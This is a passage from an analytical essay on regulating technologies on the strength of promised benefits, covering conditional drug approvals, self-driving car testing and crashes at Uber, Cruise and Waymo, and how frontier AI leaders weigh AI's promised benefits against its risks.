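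Regulators have a good defence of these policies. Patients with fatal diseases get sicker or die while a regulator waits, and some early decisions have proved right. In 2001 the FDA gave accelerated approval to imatinib, a pill for a form of leukaemia, because it cleared cancerous cells from patients' blood. Longer studies then found that most patients lived for many years. If the FDA had waited for survival data, some of them would have died before they could get the drug.

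Conditional approval can also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise collect, but only if the company finishes the studies. Once the product is on sale, companies have less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The FDA has often been unable to make companies complete the studies they promised.

### How regulators can change their minds

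In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. A larger trial reported in 2019 found that it did not work, but the manufacturer contested the decision to withdraw it, and the FDA had to prove its case while the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in 2022 made withdrawal quicker and let the agency require a follow-up trial to be under way before it approves a drug.

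Conditional approvals in Japan expire, which puts the burden of proof on the company. In 2015 Japan conditionally approved HeartSheet, a patch of a patient's own muscle cells for a failing heart, after a seven-patient trial. In 2024 a government panel decided that the later data did not show a benefit, and the product left the market. Patients and insurers had been paying for it for almost nine years, so an expiry date does not guarantee a quick correction. British licences for embryo research were much shorter. Times Higher Education's *University of Warwick* (2008) reported that Warwick's licence lasted one year and lapsed when the project found no funding.

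Under Medicare's rule, patients could get the warfarin test only by joining a study that would help show whether it worked. Unlike the FDA, Medicare had not campaigned for the test and had no position to defend. When an early randomized trial in 2007 found that the test added little to good monitoring, the FDA's Lesko helped write a rebuttal and pointed to the trials still to come. An agency that has publicly championed a product will find it harder to admit that the product has failed, so it helps if a separate body decides whether to pay.

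All of these arrangements depend on the danger ending when an approval ends. That is roughly true of a gene test or a patch of muscle cells, but ending an approval would not stop a pig virus that had already spread from a transplant patient to other people. ISOU therefore wants laboratories to be able, before the first British transplant, to test patients and their close contacts for animal infections. Under the AI bills now before Congress, ending an approval would likewise not end the danger from a model whose files people had already copied.

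## Self-driving cars and the argument from lives saved

Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians don't get to consent when a company tests a self-driving car on their street, so developers have needed a reason for everyone to accept the danger. Their main reason is that human drivers are dangerous too, and computers don't drink, text or fall asleep. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error causes over 90% of crashes, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

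Some people concluded that delaying self-driving cars would cause deaths. Mark Rosekind, who ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked in 2016: "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" He later took a job at the self-driving company Zoox. The same year, Elon Musk of Tesla told reporters that if their articles put people off autonomous vehicles, they were "killing people". Supporters of fast AI development now similarly argue that people will die if cures are delayed.

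The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a computer might not have avoided the crashes that people caused. In 2020, researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied more than 5,000 crashes and estimated that only about a third happened because a driver failed to notice something or was incapacitated, such as by alcohol. To prevent most of the others, developers would also have to make their cars drive more cautiously than people do, for example by keeping to the speed limit when a passenger is in a hurry.

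### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the think tank RAND, tried to count the lives that waiting would cost. Kalra had testified with Rosekind at a U.S. Senate hearing on self-driving cars. Their model compares yearly road deaths in a future with self-driving cars and a future without them. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, users choose the inputs:

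- how much people would drive without the new cars, and how much more they would drive with them
- how fast ordinary cars become safer
- when self-driving cars go on sale, and how quickly they spread
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones

RAND illustrated the model with two scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
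| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified calculation explains the difference. Lives saved per year roughly equal the deaths expected without self-driving cars, times the share of miles those cars drive, times their safety advantage. With 37,000 expected deaths, cars that drove 5% of miles and were 10% safer than human drivers would save about 185 people a year, while cars that drove 80% of miles and were 90% safer would save about 26,600. The early cars save few lives themselves, but selling them early matters because the technology improves with driving experience and drivers take decades to replace their old cars. In the early-release scenario, self-driving cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035.

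In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. They reported that waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer than human drivers never saved more lives in the long run than introducing them earlier, and sometimes led to more than half a million additional deaths. Waiting saved about as many lives only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they thought implausible.

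RAND's argument is much better than arguments that compare a hoped-for benefit with a complete halt, because it quantifies the delay. But the delay in its example lasts 20 years, and most disputes about self-driving cars concern much shorter ones, such as a few more months of testing. The lost lives average 26,000 per year of delay, but a pause by one company would lead to far fewer deaths because its rivals would keep working. The model also assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so it doesn't support careless testing of prototypes.

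Kalra herself thought the cars should be released when their safety was "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a bad crash might stop the whole industry. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) also argued that winning public trust would require automated vehicles to match or exceed the safety people already expect. A company that wants to save lives has to plan for a backlash, even though one may be unreasonable if the cars are safer on average.

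The assumption about learning is also uncertain. More miles help only if they include new situations, engineers study what went wrong, and the next version does not introduce new faults. Driving the same easy route a thousand times may teach a company very little. Companies also don't share most of what they learn with their rivals.

It is also hard to tell when a car has become 10% safer than a person. In a 2016 study, Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet that was exactly that dangerous would have about a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need 275 million miles with no deaths to be 95% confident that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, and billions of miles to show that they were 10% safer. Non-fatal crashes are much more common,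 so a company could measure their rate sooner, but a car that avoids minor crashes might still be bad at avoiding deadly ones.

Finally, the model adds up lives without distinguishing between the people affected. A policy could save many drivers while putting pedestrians in more danger. Starr found that people accept far less risk when they have not chosen it, and pedestrians near a test car have not chosen the risk it poses. A large net saving of lives still matters, but this is a good reason to require developers to take cheap precautions.

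Kalra's husband had worked on Google's driverless car and was president of Nuro, a self-driving company he had co-founded. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the research. The model's assumptions are public, so readers can check them.

### States compete for test cars

By 2017 many cities were competing to host tests of self-driving cars, hoping for a share of a market that forecasters expected to be worth $42 billion by 2025. Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, said a city could "put up red tape or roll out the red carpet". Developers brought jobs and prestige, and Uber at first gave free rides. In return, developers wanted few permits and little paperwork.

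California required companies to get a permit to test self-driving cars and to report publicly on the testing. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they did not count as autonomous because a person still had to watch them. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and criticized California's regulations.

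Ducey had signed an executive order in 2015 that let companies test self-driving cars with or without a person inside. Its preamble mentioned economic growth and jobs as well as safer roads. The order did not tell the state transport department to require applications, so companies did not have to show the state a safety plan. The order is close to promissory regulation, though competition for jobs would explain it almost as well.

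The federal auto safety regulator, NHTSA, published guidance in 2016 and 2017 that invited companies to write safety assessments, but companies did not have to submit them, and the agency did not approve or reject them. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made it easier to exempt self-driving cars from federal vehicle standards, but the Senate never passed its own version.

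Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thinks the way people describe self-driving cars encourages weak regulation. In a 2018 article, *Machine Learning, Social Learning and the Governance of Self-Driving Cars*, he argued that the word "autonomous" is misleading. Companies decide where the cars go, what they learn from and who sees the results. But the word suggests a machine that only needs time to learn to drive, so governments seem to have little to do except let it learn. Stilgoe discussed a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and asked whether society, as well as the company, was learning from such crashes.

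For a later study, *How Can We Know a Self-Driving Car Is Safe?* (2021), Stilgoe interviewed 50 people who develop or research the technology. Some treated safety as a matter of statistics, while others wanted to know why a system behaved as it did and how its makers had tested it. The public, he added, would ask what the cars were for and who would benefit. His argument helps explain why officials who believed in the promised safety gains asked so few questions about testing, though it doesn't show that the promises were false.

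### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

1. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.
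2. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.
3. At 1.2 seconds, the software recognized that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that it would not brake for false alarms. It gave the human operator no warning during that second.
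4. By then the car could no longer avoid her. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it only began to slow gradually.
5. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled that system whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that its own sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

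Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers could watch operators through a camera in each car but seldom did, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking rules on phone use in less than a year. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety.

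The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Toxicologists had found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood. But Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators routinely saw people cross in the middle of the road. Prosecutors chose not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

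Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put a second person back in each car, made the software brake immediately in emergencies, and worked with Volvo to keep the car's own braking system on. Uber could have taken these precautions before the crash, and the nine months it needed for them were far shorter than RAND's 20-year delay. In 2020 Uber sold the division to Aurora, another developer.

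It is hard to show that the hope of saving lives led Uber to take these risks. The reasons Uber gave investigators were practical. It wanted more cars on the road and fewer false alarms. More cars meant more miles, which fits the belief that driving experience makes the technology safer. But Uber was behind Waymo, Google's sister company, and Uber's founder had described self-driving cars as a threat to Uber's existence. Uber might have made the same choices if it had cared only about its market position.

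Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. By November 2019 Arizona still had no process for reviewing applications, and the NTSB recommended that it create one. The board also told the Senate that month that it remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers testing on public roads (NTSB, 2019).

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made the promise of safer roads central to its case for expansion. In 2023 it bought newspaper advertisements saying that humans are terrible drivers. In its annual report that year, General Motors said that because self-driving cars could help save lives, Cruise's goal was to deliver its services "as soon as possible", though it added that safety would decide how fast Cruise grew. San Francisco's fire chief complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews, but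 in August a state commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout the city at all hours.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her. But an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and a map error kept it from detecting that the car was already in the lane where it was supposed to stop.

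Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company had told regulators. More than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a woman before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. Employees decided to play a video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". In at least three meetings, connection problems probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company also kept showing reporters a video that ended before the car hit the woman. Its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

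California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. General Motors reported its quarterly earnings the same day (Fortune, 2024). Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

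Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and an obsession with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone, though there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when officials missed the dragging. The firm worked for both Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

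The promise of saving lives may explain some of Cruise's hurry to expand, since General Motors gave it as a reason. It is a poor explanation for Cruise's silence about the dragging, because telling the regulators would not have delayed the technology. The silence looks more like an ordinary attempt to protect the company's reputation.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the subsidiary. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and the lost permit had made both problems worse, but investors' willingness to wait for a return would have mattered even without them.

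### Waymo's safety record

Waymo had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. It compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
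|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |

The injury total comes from Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. They had only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. A few more of these crashes would noticeably change the 95% reduction, but would not erase it.

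Outside researchers have also found a safety benefit. In July 2026 the IIHS reported that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Austin was an exception (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026). Hughes cautioned that crash data are much harder to interpret for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers (*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, 2026).

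The evidence has other limits. Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The average human driver in the comparison includes drunk people and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in a few crashes involving Waymo cars. A fleet with a good average safety record can also have a particular fault. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, and the company had to recall its software.

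Even with these limits, the evidence strongly suggests that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers in the places where the cars operate. The central promise was broadly right, at least for one company in several cities. Keeping those cars out of a similar city would probably lead to more injuries, and the number can now be estimated. Waymo estimated that at 4 million miles a week it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. The true number depends on whether its passengers would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home.

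Waymo's record also weakens one part of the argument for early release. Kalra and Groves thought cars were unlikely to improve quickly without widespread use. But in December 2023, after only about 7 million driverless miles in a country where people drive about 3 trillion miles a year, Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Waymo did not have to put thousands of mediocre cars on the road first, although it did take a long time. Google began the project in 2009, and Waymo is still far from selling a car that can drive anywhere.

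Waymo's success does not justify what Uber and Cruise did. Keeping a second person in each test car or telling regulators about an injured woman would hardly have slowed progress, and Waymo got further than either company. Their failures probably delayed the industry and reduced trust in it.

### Tesla and the federal rules

Waymo's results provide little evidence about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, which use different software and rely on cameras. Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026 it started removing that employee from some cars. By then Tesla had reported more than a dozen crashes to NHTSA, but it had asked the agency to keep its descriptions of them confidential, so outsiders could not judge who was at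 fault.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, which has given outsiders useful data that the voluntary safety assessments never provided. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed some of the reporting rules and announced plans to rewrite vehicle standards that assume a human driver. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, talked about a race with China, so the promise of fewer deaths was not the only motive.

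Federal law has limited each manufacturer to 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. A House bill from February 2026 proposed raising the limit to 90,000 and requiring companies to make a documented argument that their cars are safe. That exchange is more reasonable than the one Arizona offered Uber, as long as someone outside the company checks the argument. To judge whether Tesla's cars save lives, a regulator would need to know how many miles they drive without supervision, what happened in each crash, and how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

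## What AI companies promise, and how they set it against risk

Self-driving car companies mainly promised fewer road deaths, a promise outsiders can test by counting crashes. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, promise benefits in almost every part of life. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth project mentioned no dangers, but the leaders of these companies also warn about the models they build. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

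OpenAI stated its aims in its founding announcement in December 2015 and again in its Charter in April 2018. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in two essays, *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the benefits of AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) gives the second essay's publication date as January 26, 2026. Google DeepMind researchers wrote a long safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in April 2025. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023.

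| Text | Benefit | Date | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding announcement | Too large to fathom | None | Equally great damage if people build or use AI badly |
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI that benefits all of humanity | None | A race that leaves no time for safety |
| *The Intelligence Age* | "Massive prosperity" | Superintelligence perhaps within "a few thousand days" | Lost jobs, and AI that only the rich can afford |
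| *The Gentle Singularity* | Abundant intelligence and energy | New insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, abundance in the 2030s | AI with the wrong goals, and whole classes of jobs disappearing |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Defeat of most diseases, much less poverty | 5–10 years after powerful AI, which might arrive in 2026 | Better surveillance and propaganda for dictators |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Economic growth of 10–20% a year | Powerful AI perhaps in 1–2 years | Hostile AI, terrorism, dictatorship, mass unemployment, unforeseen effects |
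| Google DeepMind's safety paper | Higher living standards, faster science | AGI plausible by 2030 | Harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Cures for many common causes of death | None | Slowing AI down |

Altman took the phrase "too cheap to meter", one of his best known, from the nuclear industry. In 2024 he said that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was a "nice aspiration" and not a literal statement, according to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024). Nine months later he wrote that it was "well within grasp". He reasoned that once machines can build data centres, the cost of intelligence will fall to nearly the cost of electricity, which utilities still meter.

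Sam Altman used one of the dangers of AI as a reason to build faster. He warned in *The Intelligence Age* that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over. Axios pointed out that he did not address the fear that a superintelligent AI might turn on its makers, and that OpenAI was about to raise around $6 billion from investors.

### Amodei's case for fast cures

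Amodei gave the most detailed argument for the benefits. By powerful AI he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies. His argument about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* goes like this:

1. Roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
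2. A very small number of people make these discoveries, and they could often have made them sooner. Biologists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This suggests that the field is short of talent more than equipment.
3. Powerful AI would supply that talent. It would design experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out, and it could pursue many discoveries at once.
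4. Discoveries would come at least ten times as fast, so biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. They could not make 100 years of progress in one year, because cells take days to grow and trials take months or longer.

Amodei calls these numbers guesses. The claim about talent matters most, and it is hard to check because a few people may make most of the discoveries by having the best laboratories, and because almost any discovery looks overdue once someone has made it. Gene therapists had the right basic idea by 1990 but spent decades learning how human bodies react to the viruses they used. Cleverer researchers might have switched to safer viruses sooner, but would still have had to learn a good deal from patients.

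He also expects faster clinical trials, because a very effective treatment needs fewer patients to prove that it works. His example is the COVID vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. But COVID was so common that researchers could count infections within months. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might have to wait many years to see who became ill.

### Four arguments for going ahead

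The simplest argument is that the benefits outweigh the risks if developers take precautions. Altman wrote in 2024 that because the upside was so tremendous, "we owe it to ourselves, and the future" to work out how to navigate the risks. Amodei called the risks "the only thing standing between us and" a fundamentally positive future. In his view, safety work helps deliver the benefits, since a catastrophe would prevent them.

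This argument relies on precautions, which limit the risk only if someone is willing to postpone the benefit when the precautions fall short. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably act on what people really want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not say what OpenAI would do if it could build superintelligence before solving that problem.

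Another argument is that someone else will build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Altman said on a podcast in July 2025 that if OpenAI did not move quickly, AI might end up with people who cared less about its effects on society (Fortune, 2025). Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

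While several companies are close together, one company's withdrawal would plausibly change little, but it is harder to believe that each of them is the careful one. The argument also doesn't depend on the technology having any benefits, since a company could say the same about a weapon it expected to do only harm.

Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, cites AI's benefits to explain why nobody will stop developing it. He wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very difficult to impose any restraints on it. He blamed the trillions of dollars a year that companies could earn, and complained that American policymakers had mostly rejected even the modest rules he supported. So he thinks the expected payoff is making society accept too much risk. But he is describing other people's behaviour, and rivalry with China could explain much of it.

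Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (quoted in Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*). Regulators should not ignore this possibility. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, every year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

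But the calculation leaves out deaths that AI might cause, which economists try to include in their formal models of the question. It also treats AI as a single thing that governments can only speed up or slow down. A rule that made companies test whether their largest models could help someone make biological weapons would not delay software that looks for tumours in scans. And if failing to prevent a death is murder, a government that turns down a promising drug trial also commits murder.

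The argument that delay would lead to more deaths also conflicts with the argument that rivals would build AI anyway. If rivals would build it nearly as fast, one company's pause would delay the cures only slightly and lead to few deaths. If its pause would lead to many deaths because its rivals are far behind, the company has time to be careful. Only a halt that nearly everyone joined would delay the cures by much, and Amodei thinks such a halt is impossible.

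OpenAI's Charter makes a fourth argument, that only a company at the frontier can make AI safe. OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Some faults probably appear only in the strongest models. Amodei adds that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often a neat theory about its behaviour is wrong. MacKenzie's finding that missile engineers had more doubts than their managers gives Amodei's point some support.

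However, outsiders can study a model without building one if its developer gives them access. Staying at the frontier is also very expensive, so a company that does it for the sake of safety soon needs investors and customers, who expect new products. OpenAI began as a non-profit that did not have to earn a return, and later set up a capped-profit company to raise money from investors. This looks like the promise-requirement cycle, where the requirement is to keep up with the frontier.

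In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI left the details to later agreements.

### Close readings of the promises

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace* and found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

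- **Disclaiming prophecy, then prophesying.** Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and then predicts the defeat of most diseases.
- **Making AI look inevitable.** Altman describes a path from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age and writes that "deep learning worked", without mentioning the people who chose to fund it.
- **Admitting a risk and quickly moving past it.** Altman mentions lost jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
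- **Making the company seem essential without presenting it as a business.** Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett argues that two rivals with different cultures would have good reasons to describe the future differently, so their shared position at the frontier probably pushed them towards the same structure. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed, and two essays are too few to separate these explanations. As he acknowledges, a close reading can show how a text works but not whether readers believed it. It also cannot establish why Altman or Amodei made a particular decision.

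Some of Barkett's interpretations are strained. Altman never disclaims prophecy, and in the passage Barkett cites as evidence, he admits only that there will be serious challenges. Barkett also says that Amodei's opening caveats do nothing to narrow his predictions, but gives too little weight to the limits Amodei sets later. Amodei rejects the idea of a century of progress in one year because experiments take time. He also calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely", which is far from the permanent victory Barkett describes.

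*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Barkett did not analyse, is a good test of the idea that these leaders mention risks only to move past them. Amodei devoted most of its 20,000 words to danger, and asked for export controls on chips and limited regulation. He was willing to describe far more danger than before, but he had not changed his mind about building the technology. He concluded that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable".

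Belsunces Gonçalves makes a broader criticism of what he calls deep hype, long-term overpromising about a transformed civilization, set so far in the future that people can hardly check it now. Deep hype can keep attracting money because the promised moment never quite arrives, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints buyers. He collected statements by AI leaders and sorted the uncertainties in them into nine areas. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics.

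His best example is vague dates, which let promoters say that AGI is close enough to need investment today but too far off for anyone to call it late. He also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. That definition would do little to help a scientist recognize AGI.

The paper has serious weaknesses. Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, and recent progress has made that assumption look weak. He does not explain how he chose the statements. He also treats people who want to halt AI as part of the same political programme as Andreessen, who wants no restraints on it. He says a 2023 open letter calling for a pause followed a Senate hearing, but the letter came almost two months earlier.

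Some journalists were sceptical of these promises. Axios compared Altman's essay to earlier forecasts about steam power and electricity. Coombes was gentler in *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, which reported Amodei's idea that once the human lifespan reaches 150, most people alive today might be able to live as long as they want. Coombes thought this sounded lovely, but doubted that AI would write "extremely good novels". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine. He was kinder to Amodei's essay on AI's dangers, which slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic (thezvi, *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

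A few articles are too small a sample to represent the press as a whole, but the 2025 Pew survey suggests that the public was unconvinced. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the public was very worried about AI, while AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions. If he is right, the promises have influenced officials more than voters. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict this, since officials support the technology without seeing the laboratory work.

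### What AI had delivered by December 2026

Altman's forecasts for specific years have done well. He said that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find new insights. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticized AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark, but accepted that AI can now solve major ones. Altman also said that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, though only as a proof of concept.

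Software has advanced just as fast. In January 2026 Amodei cited an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic's best model could complete tasks that took a person about four hours, with a 50% success rate. By November public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029, a date that no longer looks extravagant (Fortune (2026)). Altman's forecast that data centres will hold more cognitive capacity than all of humanity, possibly by late 2028, cannot yet be judged (Fortune (2026)).

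The gains in science are real but smaller than Altman suggested. In June 2025 he wrote that scientists were reporting being two or three times more productive with AI. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that is enough time to do about a fifth more work. The estimate is rough, because AI may also let scientists do things they could not do before.

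About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, testing and checking become the bottleneck. Amodei had predicted that experiments would limit progress, but he also expected AI to find ways around such limits over time. The survey shows little sign of that yet.

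The promised cures are not due yet. Amodei imagined that, if powerful AI came early, his whole list might come true 7 to 12 years after he wrote it, between 2031 and 2036. Some early results are encouraging. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients with a lung-scarring disease who took the highest dose of rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to discover, gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. But the trial had only 71 patients.

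Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, concluded that AI was clearly speeding up biology, but that clinical evidence did not yet support predictions such as the elimination of most cancer. The article is weak evidence, though its conclusion fits how long clinical trials take. Some of the promises will be hard to check even at their deadlines. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing it yet.

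Economic growth is further from what Amodei described. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, and at 20% it doubles in less than four. American output grew by about 2% in 2025, a rate at which it would double in 35 years. Amodei noted that data centres already accounted for a substantial share of American growth. But that growth comes mostly from spending on building AI, which doesn't show how much AI will add to the economy once companies use it widely.

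AI has advanced fastest at work that people can do and check on a computer. The skills this work requires can be dangerous without any further breakthrough, since a model that can spend a day repairing software without help is also better at breaking into it. But cures have to go through laboratories and trials, and faster economic growth requires companies to reorganize how they work. People are therefore exposed to some of the danger years before most of the promised benefits can reach them.

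## Calculating how much risk AI's benefits would justify

The leaders who argue that AI's benefits justify its risks have not said how large a risk would be too large. A few economists and philosophers have tried to work it out. Most of the numbers in their models are guesses, but the models show which guesses affect the answer most.

### Wealth against extinction

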